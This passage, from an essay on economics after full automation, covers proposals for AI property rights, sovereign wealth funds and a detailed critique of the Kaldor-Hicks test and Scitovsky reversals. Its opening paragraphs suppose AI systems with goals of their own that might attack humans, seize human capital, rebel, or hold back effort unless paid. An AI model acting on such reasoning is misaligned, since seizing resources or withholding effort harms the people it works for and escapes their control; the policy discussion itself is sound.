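In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems need property of their own. They compare humans and an AI with different goals to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They argue that if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small, profitable trades over a long period, and both would lose those profits by fighting.

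They have also made an economic argument, by analogy with forced labour. Someone who can't keep anything they earn has little reason to work well or find better ways of doing things, and the same might be true of an AI with goals of its own. Matthew Barnett, who has written widely on the economics of AI, argues that AI systems would have less reason to rebel if they had lawful ways to pursue their goals. Guive Assadi argues for AI property rights on the grounds that AI systems that own things would hesitate to seize what humans own, because doing so would weaken the rules that protect their own possessions.

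The economic argument for giving AI systems property depends on whether they need to be paid to work well. Today's systems write code and answer questions without wages. If their successors also work well without pay, giving them property would not increase output. If some hold back effort unless they are paid, a share of the proceeds might be enough to motivate them, without giving them the machines.

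The argument about peace is harder to dismiss, but it requires trade with humans to be worth more to the AI than taking what they have. After full automation, people will have little labour to sell, so they could offer mostly capital, which a hostile AI could take. AI systems might also respect one another's property but not ours, just as human societies have often protected their own members' property while seizing land from outsiders.

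Property rights for AI might prevent a war and still undermine the idea that people will live on income from what they own. A researcher who studies the gradual loss of human influence, commenting on Trammell's essay, expects rapid change to keep creating new kinds of capital that AI systems understand better than people do. Ordinary investors then couldn't simply buy a slice of everything, and the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero without any theft.

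### What concentrated control costs other people

Pooling keeps the small owners' income at 18 only as long as whoever controls the machines keeps paying them. In June 2026, Trammell and Ho compared the main proposals for sharing income after AGI by how much control each gives citizens.

A universal basic income pays everyone cash, but citizens can influence the machines only by electing politicians, who can tax and regulate companies that do business in the country. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns capital on its citizens' behalf, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's supports public services. Universal basic capital gives people their own shares, so they can vote and receive dividends without relying on the state.

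Trammell and Ho add a more extreme version in which each citizen can direct, shut down or destroy some of the machines. People could then switch off capital much as workers withhold their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this sounds cartoonish, and that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. They also note that, in a working democracy, a sovereign fund that uses its votes aggressively may give people more influence over companies than millions of scattered shareholders would have.

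People who want more than a basic income worry that the payments might stop. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after industrialization, perhaps partly because elites needed educated workers, who could organize and strike. After full automation, elites wouldn't need these workers. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. But they understand why someone would want a firmer guarantee than the continued cooperation of the wealthy.

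In their earlier essay, Trammell and Patel suggested that people might keep some power because they could still do great damage, for example with biological weapons. The researcher who commented on it replied that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A state might even respond by keeping its population small and closely watched.

If control matters so much, the government could give people cash to buy voting shares, but Trammell and Ho offer several reasons why this might not be enough. People who are used to living on wages might save too little. Capital might also be cheaper to manage on a large scale, which could make a sovereign fund an efficient way to pool it. And concentrated control could create what economists call an externality, a harm to people who had no part in causing it. For example, the owner of a fleet of self-replicating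 drones could use it to gain political power. Someone who buys a voting share to guard against this pays the full price, even though the purchase also protects their neighbours.

The externality is also a problem for voluntary pooling. Suppose the 300 units of capital belong to 300 people with one unit each. Joining the pool raises a person's income from 0.05 to 0.06. If everyone joins, the manager becomes powerful enough that each small owner would give up 0.02 a year to be safe from him, so they would all be better off if nobody joined. But one person's unit makes almost no difference to the manager's power, so each of them gains by joining, whatever the others do. A fund that the small owners control together could avoid this if it earned the same 6 percent and they really could control it.

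## What is the Kaldor-Hicks test, and would concentration pass it?

If the large owners take over the small owners' 300 units of capital, they gain 18 a year and the small owners lose 15. The obvious way to judge the transfer is to compare how much the money matters to each group. In the 1930s, economists began to doubt that they could make such comparisons scientifically, and with the Kaldor-Hicks test they tried to keep recommending policies without making them.

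### Why economists wanted the test

When Lionel Robbins published *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), most English economists shared Alfred Marshall's view that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from rich to poor raises total satisfaction as long as production doesn't suffer. Robbins objected to comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. We can find out whether a woman prefers a loaf of bread to sixpence by asking her or by watching what she buys. But if one man has £1,000 a year and another has £2,000, and each insists that he gets more out of an extra pound, no observation can settle the argument. Robbins wrote that even testing their blood wouldn't measure their satisfaction.

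The objection undermines arguments for inequality too. Robbins imagined someone who claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. We could call the claim hateful, but we couldn't disprove it, and we couldn't prove our own assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction either. By the same reasoning, a robot owner who claims to enjoy wealth more than other people do has no scientific evidence for it.

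Robbins was willing for economists to keep comparing people, as long as they admitted that equal capacity for satisfaction was an ethical assumption from outside their science. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 article in which he described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and called it morally revolting, in most cases, not to treat people as equals in political calculations. Others think he conceded too much to the sceptics. Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that happiness is more basic than people's choices, and that economists shouldn't study choices alone.

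The dispute soon extended to free trade. In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports, and bread became cheaper while landowners lost income. According to Encyclopedia.com's article on welfare economics, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that claiming the country had gained more than the landlords lost required treating people as equal in some sense. Without that assumption, economists couldn't recommend even the repeal. Cayford (2023) recounts in *The Costly Betrayal of Cost-Benefit's Promise* that Nicholas Kaldor opened his 1939 reply with the worry that the economist as an adviser would be "completely stultified".

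Kaldor argued that the case for repeal didn't require comparing people's satisfactions. In a passage quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, he says an economist only has to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who suffered. He considered whether the landlords should actually receive the money a political question. This split welfare economics into a part about production, where economists could give advice, and a part about distribution. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concludes that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency.

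Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the economist's problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. To combine the readings, the economist must choose how much weight to give each, and equal weighting is only one option. Hicks therefore adopted Kaldor's method. He held that an economy falls short of an optimum as long as some reorganization would produce a net gain from which the losers could be compensated, with something left over.

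The method is most convincing when a change yields more of everything. In an example from Interfluidity, a country that makes 50 bottles of wine and 40 bolts of cloth opens its borders, specializes in wine, and ends up with 60 bottles and 50 bolts. Its cloth-makers may end up picking grapes for low pay, but the larger quantities could be shared out so that everyone is at least as well off as before. If a change yields more wine and less cloth, whether it passes the test can depend on who gets what, and it's even possible for both the change and its reversal to pass.

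### The two versions, applied to the transfer

Economists now distinguish two versions of the test, which Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, state as follows:

- **Kaldor's version** approves a change if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off.
- **Hicks's version** rejects a change if the people who would lose could fully compensate the people who would gain for giving it up, and still be better off.

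Neither version requires anyone to pay. The second has Hicks's name, although his 1939 paper states the test in Kaldor's form.

The transfer passes both tests. After it, the large owners could pay the small owners 15 a year and still have 3 more than before. To stop it, the small owners would have to offer the large owners at least 18 a year, which they couldn't do because their whole income is 15.

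But the test's result depends on what the transfer replaces. As Choi points out, the test always compares two particular situations, and here there are at least three: everyone manages their own capital, the large owners manage it for everyone, or the large owners take it.

| Change | Winners gain | Losers lose | Left over after full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From separate management to transfer | 18 | 15 | 3 |
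| From separate management to pooling | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| From pooling to transfer | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Once the capital is pooled, taking it from the small owners adds nothing to output, so the large owners could not compensate them and still gain. The transfer therefore passes the test when compared with separate management, but not when compared with pooling. Anyone who uses the test to defend concentration has to show that pooling wouldn't work.

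The size of the loss hardly affects whether a transfer passes the test. In the first row, the small owners lose five dollars for every dollar of extra output. If they had been earning 5.9 percent instead of 5, the transfer would still pass, even though they would lose 17.7 and the economy would gain only 0.3, or one dollar for every 59 they lose.

Paying compensation can also reduce output, which the simple arithmetic leaves out. Hicks wrote that almost any method of paying it, such as a change in taxes, affects production, and that an economist should subtract any loss before approving a reform. If every dollar the large owners hand over costs the economy more than 20 cents in lost output, paying the small owners 15 uses up the whole gain of 3. This is a low threshold if Trammell and Patel are right that taxes on capital will do much more damage after full automation.

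Hicks also considered the closure of a firm whose workers and equipment might be worth more elsewhere. He measured the loss as the compensation customers would need for the missing product plus the compensation producers would need for lower earnings. The gain is the extra value the workers and equipment produce in their new uses. He warned that we should be very sure the resources will move to better uses before we shut firms down. The same check applies to machines. If the large owners earn 6 percent only because they hold the best private stakes, the 300 units will earn them 5 percent, and the transfer fails the test because they gain exactly the 15 that the small owners lose.

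A full calculation would include harms other than lost income. Suppose there are 300 small owners, and each would need 0.02 a year to make up for living under someone powerful enough to control all the machines. Together they would need 15 for their lost income and 6 for the danger, or 21 in total. The large owners gain only 18, so they could not fully compensate the small owners, and the transfer fails Kaldor's version. It still passes Hicks's version, because the large owners would want 18 to give up the transfer and the small owners have only 15 to offer, however much they dread it.

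### Why concentration needs extra output

The bottom row of the table reflects a general result. If the quantities of goods are fixed and people have already made every mutually beneficial trade, no new division of the goods can pass Kaldor's version of the test. If the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, then sharing the same goods differently from the start could have made somebody better off without making anyone worse off, so the original division wouldn't have been Pareto efficient.

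With 100 units and two people who always want more, moving from 50–50 to 99–1 gives one person 49 units and takes 49 from the other. Compensating the loser would use up the whole gain, and the same is true of moving back. So neither concentrating a fixed stock of goods nor sharing it equally passes the test.

Moving Ada's robot to Ben passed the test, even though output fell, because the two had not yet traded. If markets worked well, Ben would have bought the robot. Once people have made such trades, a forced transfer of ownership can pass only if it changes what the economy produces.

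### From compensation to willingness to pay

Governments can't list every possible way of sharing goods after a reform, so analysts usually count money instead. Interfluidity quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's description of the method, which is to ask each person how much they would pay for the change, count any compensation they demand as negative, and approve the change if the total is positive. Cayford notes that American presidents from Reagan to Biden have required a cost-benefit analysis of this kind for policies with an impact over $100 million.

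Economists can measure a person's gain in two ways. The compensating variation is the most she could give up after the change and still be as well off as she was before it. The equivalent variation is the least she would accept instead of the change. The sum of everyone's compensating variations roughly corresponds to Kaldor's version of the test, and the sum of equivalent variations to Hicks's. The New Palgrave explains that adding up gains is logically sound if there is only one good or if relative prices stay the same. The example of the 300 units meets this condition because it counts only income. In general, a positive total is necessary but not sufficient for the winners to be able to compensate the losers. When relative prices change, the total can be positive even for a move between two efficient divisions of a fixed stock, where the winners could not fully compensate the losers and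 still gain.

Willingness to pay also rises with wealth. Suppose a new park would do every visitor as much good as a 1 percent rise in income. Someone with $20,000 a year would pay about $200 for it, and someone with $20 million would pay about $200,000. One rich visitor then counts as much as 1,000 poorer ones, although the park does each of them the same amount of good. Hicks had objected to combining people's satisfactions because nobody could justify one set of weights over another. But adding up dollars to measure well-being also involves choosing weights, because it counts every dollar equally regardless of who has it.

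The effect could become extreme after a transfer. If nobody compensates the small owners, they have no income and can't pay for anything. Suppose the next decision is whether machines should make medicine for them or yachts for the large owners. The small owners could bid nothing for the medicine. But if they already had it and an analyst asked how much they would accept to give it up, they might refuse any sum. The test's result would depend almost entirely on who owned the medicine to begin with.

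### Does the test favour the rich?

The legal scholar Zachary Liscow argued in 2018 that efficiency analysis gives the rich extra legal entitlements for free. According to Choi, who is responding to this argument, Liscow calls an efficient policy "rich-biased" if people tend to get more from it as they become richer, and "neutral" if wealth makes no difference. A government that builds parks according to willingness to pay will spend more on parks for the rich, even if poor visitors would enjoy them just as much. Giving everyone the same amount of cash would be neutral, because people value a dollar at one dollar whatever their wealth.

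Choi replies that this leaves out who pays for the parks. In 2017, the average American taxpayer in the bottom half by income paid about $694 in federal income tax, while the average in the top tenth was about $132,168. A new national park might well be worth more to the rich, but probably not 190 times more. If everyone values it at 1 percent of income, as in the example above, poor taxpayers get more for each dollar of tax than rich ones do, because the rich pay a larger share of their income in tax. Choi admits that no member of Congress would raise the top tax rate by 0.001 percent in response to a regulation that helps the rich. But he thinks it reasonable to assume that, across the whole budget, governments will pay for new spending much as they pay for existing spending.

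Choi also finds Liscow's definition of bias odd when applied to ordinary law. Under it, a rule that makes arsonists pay for whatever they burn down is rich-biased, because the rich own more buildings. To avoid this bias, a theft law might have to protect mopeds but not Rolls-Royces. Choi also asks why, if the aim is to help the poor, we should stop at neutral policies instead of preferring those that help them most.

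These are good replies about parks, but they do little to defend the transfer of capital, which is funded by the small owners' loss of 15 a year and not by taxes on the rich. The small owners might recover some of that loss through the tax system. In Choi's figures, the top tenth paid an average of 21.5 percent of income in federal income tax and the bottom half paid 4 percent. At those rates, the government would collect 3.87 more from the large owners and 0.60 less from the small ones. If it gave the small owners the entire difference, they would recover less than a quarter of their after-tax loss. Choi's arson example even counts against the transfer, since a rule that protects everyone's property equally would forbid taking the small owners' capital.

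The transfer also fits Liscow's definition of rich-bias, though for a different reason than in the parks example. If large holdings earn higher returns because they are large, then the more capital people have, the stronger their claim to everyone else's capital under the test. The test would then favour the rich even if it counted every dollar of income equally.

Glick and Lozada argue more broadly that every definition of efficiency in economics favours the wealthy, either because it depends on who owns what at the start or because it helps people who have political influence or can afford to sue quickly. Choi answers that Kaldor-Hicks analysis needs no special starting point, which is logically right because an economist can compare any two situations. But what people can offer depends on what they own in those situations. The small owners who couldn't afford to stop the transfer illustrate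 Glick and Lozada's concern.

### People whom nobody could compensate

Choi mentions in a footnote that policies can also affect who exists. If a policy encourages parents to have more children, the extra children exist only in the world with the policy. Nobody could compensate them, even hypothetically, for going back to the world without it, because they wouldn't exist there. Choi concludes that neither the Pareto standard nor the Kaldor-Hicks test can compare the two worlds.

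Moving most of the world's capital would change who can afford children and when they have them. After a century, perhaps few of the people alive would have existed without the transfer. A woman born poor who wouldn't otherwise have existed couldn't say the transfer had made her worse off, and no payment could restore her to an earlier position, because she never had one. This is a problem for the argument from growth. In the earlier example, concentration gives the economy over a fifth more capital after a century, but the test can't take into account many of the people who would enjoy the extra output.

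Digital minds, meaning software with its own experiences, would make the problem much larger if they are possible. The owner of a data centre might create or delete millions of them in a day. An analyst could limit the test to people who would exist either way, but then concentration could pass because the new owners filled their machines with suffering minds whose work paid well. Counting the new minds would require judging how their lives compare with never existing, which is even harder than the comparisons the test was meant to avoid.

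Deleting existing minds raises a different difficulty. Under Kaldor's version, the owner couldn't compensate the minds once they were gone. Under Hicks's version, the minds could prevent the deletion only by offering the owner more than the machines they run on would earn in another use, which they couldn't do if they owned nothing.

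## Can the test approve both a change and its reversal?

Transferring the 300 units of capital passed both versions of the test, and moving them back would fail both, so the example has the stability that premise 5 requires. But the example counted only income, as if the economy made a single good. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that when there are two goods, the Kaldor-Hicks test can approve a change and then approve undoing it, which economists call a Scitovsky reversal. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Scitovsky called this an "absurd result".

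### Ann, Bob and two goods

Suppose Ann and Bob are the only people in an automated economy that provides computing power and land. Ann cares twice as much about a unit of computing power as about a unit of land, and Bob is the other way round. If x is the computing power a person has and y is the land:

Ann's well-being = 2x + y

Bob's well-being = x + 2y

The economy can be in either of two states:

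| | Total computing power and land | Ann has | Bob has | Ann's well-being | Bob's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 10 and 4 | 2 and 0 | 8 and 4 | 4 | 16 |
| State 2 | 4 and 10 | 4 and 8 | 0 and 2 | 16 | 4 |

Moving from state 1 to state 2 helps Ann and hurts Bob. The move passes the test if some way of sharing state 2's goods would make up for Bob's loss. Suppose Ann takes 2 units of computing power, which keeps her at 4, where she was in state 1. Bob gets the other 2 units and all 10 units of land, which puts him at 22 instead of 16, so the move passes.

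Going back from state 2 to state 1 helps Bob and hurts Ann. If Bob takes 2 units of state 1's land, he stays at 4. Ann gets the other 2 units of land and all 10 units of computing power, which puts her at 22 instead of 16. So the return passes the test too.

In each state, Ann and Bob have already made every trade that could help them both, so neither state is wasteful. The test approves both the change and its reversal because it compares how people actually share the goods before a change with every way they could share them afterwards. It approves one direction because the goods could be divided 4 and 22, and the other because they could be divided 22 and 4, but neither division has to take place.

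A utility possibility curve shows the most well-being one person can have for each level of the other's, given the goods available. These are some points on the two curves:

| Ann's well-being | Most Bob can have in state 1 | Most Bob can have in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 22 |
| 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 18 | 9 | 0 |

The curves cross where both people have 12. State 2 has plenty of land, so it offers more when Bob, who prefers land, is richer. State 1 has plenty of computing power and offers more when Ann is richer. In the reversal, the richer person in each state is the one whose preferences don't match what is plentiful there, with Bob richer in State 1 and Ann richer in State 2.

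### Scitovsky's double test

Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Under the definitions in *The Compensation Principle and the National Income Test* (Montesano, 2007), a change must therefore pass both Kaldor's and Hicks's versions of the test.

The double test can't approve both a change and its reversal, but often it approves neither. It can't rank states 1 and 2. It also can't rank any two efficient ways of sharing the same goods, because neither passes Kaldor's version against the other. This is a large gap, because most arguments about who should own things after full automation are partly about sharing.

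Where the double test does give a verdict, it can still go round in a circle. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that someone who applies it consistently can reach inconsistent judgements. Suppose Ann and Bob can choose among three options, and each of them gets 1 unit of well-being from a meal:

| Option | Goods | Ann's well-being | Bob's well-being |
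|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 meals | 4 | 36 |
| B | 26 units of land | 11 | 30 |
| C | 12 units of computing power and 12 of land | 34 | 4 |

- **B beats A.** The land could give Ann 4 and Bob 44, but 40 meals can't give them 11 and 30.
- **C beats B.** Its goods could give Ann 11 and Bob 30.5, but 26 units of land can't give Ann 34.
- **A beats C.** The meals could give Ann 34 and Bob 6, but C's goods can't give them 4 and 36.

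Each of the three steps passes the double test, but together they lead back to the start. Interfluidity notes that Kenneth Arrow began from Scitovsky's reversals in a RAND Corporation note that became the first draft of his impossibility theorem about combining individual preferences into one social ranking.

In 1950 Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter requirement: one situation is better than another only if its whole utility possibility curve lies outside the other's. He thought a comparison of two situations should depend on everything possible in each, not on one division of the goods. The result of the double test can change with the division. Suppose Ann and Bob move from state 1 to state 2 but share the goods so that Ann has 2 and Bob has 23. The move passes the double test, although Ann is worse off than before. If they share the same goods so that Ann has 16 and Bob has 4, the test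 is inconclusive.

His requirement can't produce cycles, but it ranks even fewer pairs of states. It can't rank states 1 and 2, no matter how Ann and Bob share the goods, because the curves cross. The easiest way to satisfy it is to produce more of some goods and no less of any other.

Even then, the better situation can have a worse outcome. Lozada (2021) shows that an increase in the goods available passes Kaldor's test even if everyone ends up worse off. Suppose state 1 gains one unit of each good, but Ann now has 3 units of land and Bob has 11 units of computing power and 2 of land. Ann falls from 4 to 3 and Bob from 16 to 15. The change still passes, because dividing the same goods differently could have kept Ann at 4 and raised Bob to 19.

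### Adding up willingness to pay

The economist Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the analyst's usual shortcut, adding up what people would pay for a change, can give the wrong answer even where Kaldor's test does not.

Suppose the economy has the same goods as in state 1, but most of them move from Bob to Ann. Ann now has 10 units of computing power and 2 of land, and Bob has the other 2 units of land. Ann's well-being is 22 and Bob's is 4. Because Ann is rich and prefers computing power, its price is higher, say 2 per unit against 1 for land. At these prices, Ann would pay up to 18 to avoid going back, and Bob would need 6 in compensation, so the change has a net gain of 12. Bob would need 6 more units of land to be fully compensated, but the economy has only 4 and he already owns 2. If Ann tried to compensate him, the price of land would rise.

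Moving the goods back to Bob also passes the test. Computing power now costs 1 and land costs 2. Bob would pay up to 12 for the move, 3 more than the 9 Ann would need in compensation. Ann would want to buy 9 more units of computing power, which would bring her total to 11, but only 10 exist.

Kaldor's test rejects both of these moves. In *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) argue that the ethical judgements behind using this sum are indefensible. According to The New Palgrave, they found that the sum is never negative for moves between efficient states, and is generally positive if relative prices change. An analyst who relied on it could therefore approve almost any redistribution, to the rich or the poor.

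Blackorby and Donaldson calculate that ruling out such inconsistencies would require households to have almost identical preferences, so that everyone divides an extra dollar among goods in the same way. This isn't true of real economies, and would probably be even less true if some people needed food while others were buying fleets of spacecraft.

Total income has similar problems. Montesano describes an economy with plenty of corn and a little gold, where gold is expensive. If it switches to a lot of gold and very little corn, income at the old prices goes up while people go hungry. Income at the old prices can also fall when an economy improves. In one of his numerical examples, it falls from 37.9 to 30 even though the new economy is better by Samuelson's strict requirement. The calculation misses the improvement because it leaves out how the new economy could rearrange its production.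 For the same reason, compensation is sometimes possible even when total willingness to pay isn't positive. "Total output", as premise 2 uses it, is therefore clear only while the mix of goods stays about the same.

### How common are reversals?

Lawyers and philosophers have used reversals as an argument against cost-benefit analysis. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, reply that the occurrence of reversals is "severely limited". Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, go further and argue that reversals can't occur in the broad classes of cases that analysts deal with.

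They point out that reversals disappear if the winners compensate the losers. Suppose Ann compensates Bob when they move to state 2, so that she has 5 and he has 21.5. No division of state 1's goods can match that for both of them, so moving back fails the test. But this doesn't help an argument for concentration that doesn't require the winners to compensate anyone.

Just and colleagues also argue that a reversal can arise only between two situations that are both worse than they need to be. Suppose Ann and Bob's country has 14 plots of ground, and each plot can either hold a data centre, which provides a unit of computing power, or stay open, which provides a unit of land. States 1 and 2 are then two poor ways to use the same plots. In state 1, Bob has 8 data centres but would rather have open land. If he clears them, he has 12 units of land and his well-being rises from 16 to 24, while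 Ann loses nothing. No other use of the plots could then help one of them without hurting the other, so no further change passes the test.

In the same way, they say, governments can usually adjust a project's scale in small steps rather than choose between two fixed packages. New technology also tends to let an economy produce more of some things without producing less of others. If the economy makes good use of such a change, reversing it can't pass the test.

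Just and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that when an economy's production possibilities stay the same, a reversal requires an inferior good, meaning one that people buy less of as they get richer. Their proof measures all compensation in a single good. Neither computing power nor land is inferior for Ann or Bob, and both states are possible uses of the same 14 plots, yet the reversal occurs. If people can compensate each other only in land, the move to state 2 passes and the return fails. The results switch if they can use only computing power, and both the move and the return pass if they can use either.

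Steve Randy Waldman, who writes Interfluidity, thinks reversals come up in the most basic decisions about what to produce. In his example, an economy can make mostly bread or mostly swimming pools, and everyone wants bread first and a pool once they have enough bread. Making mostly bread is better for everyone if wealth is equal, but making mostly pools is better for everyone, including the poor, if wealth is very unequal. The poor own a small share of whatever the economy makes, so they can trade a small claim on a pool for a lot of bread that the rich don't need. If the economy made only bread, the poor would have nothing to offer the rich.

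Waldman concludes that nobody can say which economy produces more without knowing who will receive the output. But in his example, Kaldor's test approves both a change and its reversal only if one economy makes pools while wealth is equal and the other makes bread while wealth is unequal. By his own account, markets would avoid both, because firms make what people with money want to buy. If each economy produces what suits its own distribution of wealth, the test approves neither the change nor its reversal.

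Waldman and Just and colleagues therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both argue from theory rather than from a count of real policies, and both accept that the test can't rank two well-run economies that differ in who is rich. Just and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since no objective standard can rank distributions of income. Treating it as minor is reasonable for a bridge or a dam, which leaves most people about as rich as before. Waldman writes that introductory economics describes "the economics of a middle class society" and becomes less reliable as inequality grows. Moving most of the world's capital into a few hands would greatly change who is rich, so the reasoning that works for a bridge doesn't apply to it.

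### When reversals would matter after full automation

After full automation, a reversal matters only if a transfer of machines changes both who is rich and what the economy produces. If concentration means more of everything, as in the move from 57 to 60, the verdict is stable and premise 5 holds. But a few people with enormous fortunes might prefer space probes or private AI research, while millions of small owners would have bought housing and medical care.

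Production may also take time to catch up with ownership. Suppose Ann was rich and built ten data centres, and Bob has just taken over most of them. The economy is then in something like state 1, with a rich owner who would prefer land. This mismatch won't last if robots can clear and rebuild quickly, but it could last much longer if a law or treaty fixes how people may use the land.

A more lasting problem is that the new economy may not produce what is needed to compensate the losers. Suppose Ann starts with 10 plots, all data centres, and Bob with 4 plots of open land, giving her a well-being of 20 and him 8. Most of the capital then passes to Bob, who gets more out of it. Total output rises from 14 units to 16, made up of 4 units of computing power and 12 of land. Bob would have to give Ann all of it to get her back to 20. Moving the capital to Bob therefore fails Kaldor's test, even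 though the economy produces a seventh more.

If the economy can still switch between the two goods, the test approves the transfer but rejects the return. The economy could make 10 units of computing power for Ann, which restores her to 20, and 6 units of land for Bob, which gives him 12. So anyone who defends concentration because it raises output also has to show that the economy could turn the extra output into things the losers want, since otherwise it couldn't compensate them even in principle.

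### A newer measure of efficiency

In *Aggregate Efficiency with Heterogeneous Agents*, Baqaee and Burstein (2025) try to repair the method of adding up willingness to pay. They ask how much everything the economy could provide after a change can shrink while still leaving each person at least as well off as before the change. That amount is the gain in efficiency.

This measure avoids Boadway's paradox. When Ann and Bob only divided state 1's goods differently, adding up willingness to pay gave totals of 12 in one direction and 3 in the other. The new measure gives zero both ways, because it would take all of the goods to put the loser back where he or she started without hurting the other person.

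Baqaee and Burstein (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity with Heterogeneous Agents*, express the gain as a change in productivity. A score of 1.01 means that the economy could leave everyone as well off as before while using about 1 percent less labour, capital and other resources. They also show that the usual measures can be badly misleading. If people have different tastes, real GDP can fall while the economy produces more of every good. If sellers charge more than their costs, moving money from one person to another who pays higher markups can raise both real GDP and summed willingness to pay, although nobody could compensate the person who lost it.

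The measure can also allow for limits on compensation, which the Kaldor-Hicks test ignores. Baqaee and Burstein estimate that China's rise increased American productivity if workers can change industries or if the government can compensate them without side effects. They find a loss if workers are stuck in narrow industries and redistribution is impossible or very costly. After full automation, people who lose their capital could be similarly stuck, with no other way to earn a living.

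Scitovsky's reversals still occur. After a move from state 1 to state 2, Ann and Bob could throw away a quarter of the new goods and be as well off as before, because 3 units of computing power and 7.5 of land are enough to give them 4 and 16. After a move back, they could throw away a quarter of state 1's goods and keep their 16 and 4. The measure therefore shows a productivity gain of one third in both directions.

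Baqaee and Burstein acknowledge in a footnote that the ranking of two economies can depend on the starting point, but they consider this part of the measure's appeal. If everyone has the same tastes and a rule adds up well-being, a government can swap two people's possessions without changing the total. Their measure counts the compensation that the person who lost from the swap would need. They add that an analyst can't pick a convenient starting point, because the starting point is whatever situation people are actually in.

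After AGI, the test's result would depend heavily on when someone applies it. If a few people already own nearly all the machines, a plan to spread ownership counts as a gain only if it could leave those few at least as well off as they are. If ownership is still widespread, a plan to concentrate it counts as a gain only if it could leave everyone else at least as well off. The test also doesn't determine who should get the gain.

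## Does compensation that is never paid justify a change?

Premise 6 of the argument for concentration is that passing the Kaldor-Hicks test is enough to justify a change, even if the winners never compensate the losers. The founders of the test sometimes wrote as if they believed this. The economist George DeMartino's *Harming Irreparably* quotes Kaldor's remark that the fate of the landlords is "wholly irrelevant" to the arguments for free trade, and Hicks's 1941 description of any reorganization that passes the test as "an unequivocal improvement". But Hicks was describing a test of productive efficiency, and someone can agree that a change improves production and still ask why the losers should accept it.

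### When the winners pay and when they don't

If the large owners take over the small owners' 300 units of capital, they can pay for them or not:

| | Small owners' income | Large owners' income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 15 | 42 | 57 |
| Transfer, with a payment of 16 a year | 16 | 44 | 60 |
| Transfer, with no payment | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The economist Amartya Sen concluded that compensation tests are either redundant or unconvincing. If the small owners are paid, both groups gain, so the transfer is a Pareto improvement and the Kaldor-Hicks test isn't needed to justify it. If they aren't paid, they have nothing to live on, and the 16 they might have received doesn't change that.

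The test shows that an outcome such as 16 and 44 is possible, which is a reason to choose 16 and 44. To prefer 0 and 60 to the original 15 and 42, someone has to argue that the large owners' gain of 18 matters more than the small owners' loss of 15, which is the kind of comparison Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman made a similar objection to law and economics in 1980. The Pareto standard is attractive because nobody loses, and a change that passes only the Kaldor-Hicks test lacks that appeal.

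In *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), I. M. D. Little argued that economists who call a change "efficient" are recommending it, even if they say they are only measuring efficiency, because readers take such words as praise. He proposed approving a change if the losers could not profitably bribe the winners to give it up and if it leaves income no worse distributed. The unpaid transfer meets the first condition but fails the second, unless taking everything from the people who had least is an acceptable redistribution.

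### Dworkin's book

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known example of an unpaid transfer in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). A poor, sick man owns a book that is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2, but only because he needs medicine. A rich man would pay $3 for it on the slight chance that he'll want to read it. If an official takes the book and gives it to the rich man, society's wealth, measured by what people would pay, rises by $1, even though the poor man has lost his book and still can't buy medicine.

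Most people would say that the harm to the poor man outweighs the gain in wealth. Dworkin goes further and claims that the gain has no value of its own to weigh against the harm. A voluntary sale for $2.50 would increase wealth by the same $1 and leave both men better off. But the increase in wealth can't be what makes the sale good, since the seizure produces the same increase.

A defender of wealth maximization can reply that officials don't know what people would pay for their books, and that people would buy fewer books if officials could take them. When bargaining is easy, a rule that requires a sale will therefore create more wealth than a rule that allows seizure. This reply is good for books but weaker for machines, because an official could read from company accounts that large owners earn 6 percent and small owners 5 percent. It also gives the poor man no claim of his own, and protects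 him only as long as protecting him increases wealth.

Richard Posner, the legal scholar and later judge whom Dworkin was criticizing, relied on actual payment when he defended wealth maximization against a different objection. Hammond (1982), in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, quotes his reply to the objection about a person who takes enormous pleasure in hurting others. Posner says that utilitarianism might let this person do as he likes, while wealth maximization makes him pay his victims whatever they demand. That reply works only if the victims have rights and the person actually has to pay them.

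### Do gains and losses even out?

Hicks argued in 1941 that governments needn't compensate people after every change. He thought almost everyone would probably be better off eventually if a community made every change that passed the test and no others. A person who lost from a new railway might gain from cheaper cloth. DeMartino considers this kind of argument the best existing defence of the test.

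Suppose each decision gives half the population $6 and costs the other half $5, the same ratio as the gain of 18 and loss of 15 in the transfer of capital. If a coin toss determines which half each person is in, a long series of decisions works out well for nearly everybody:

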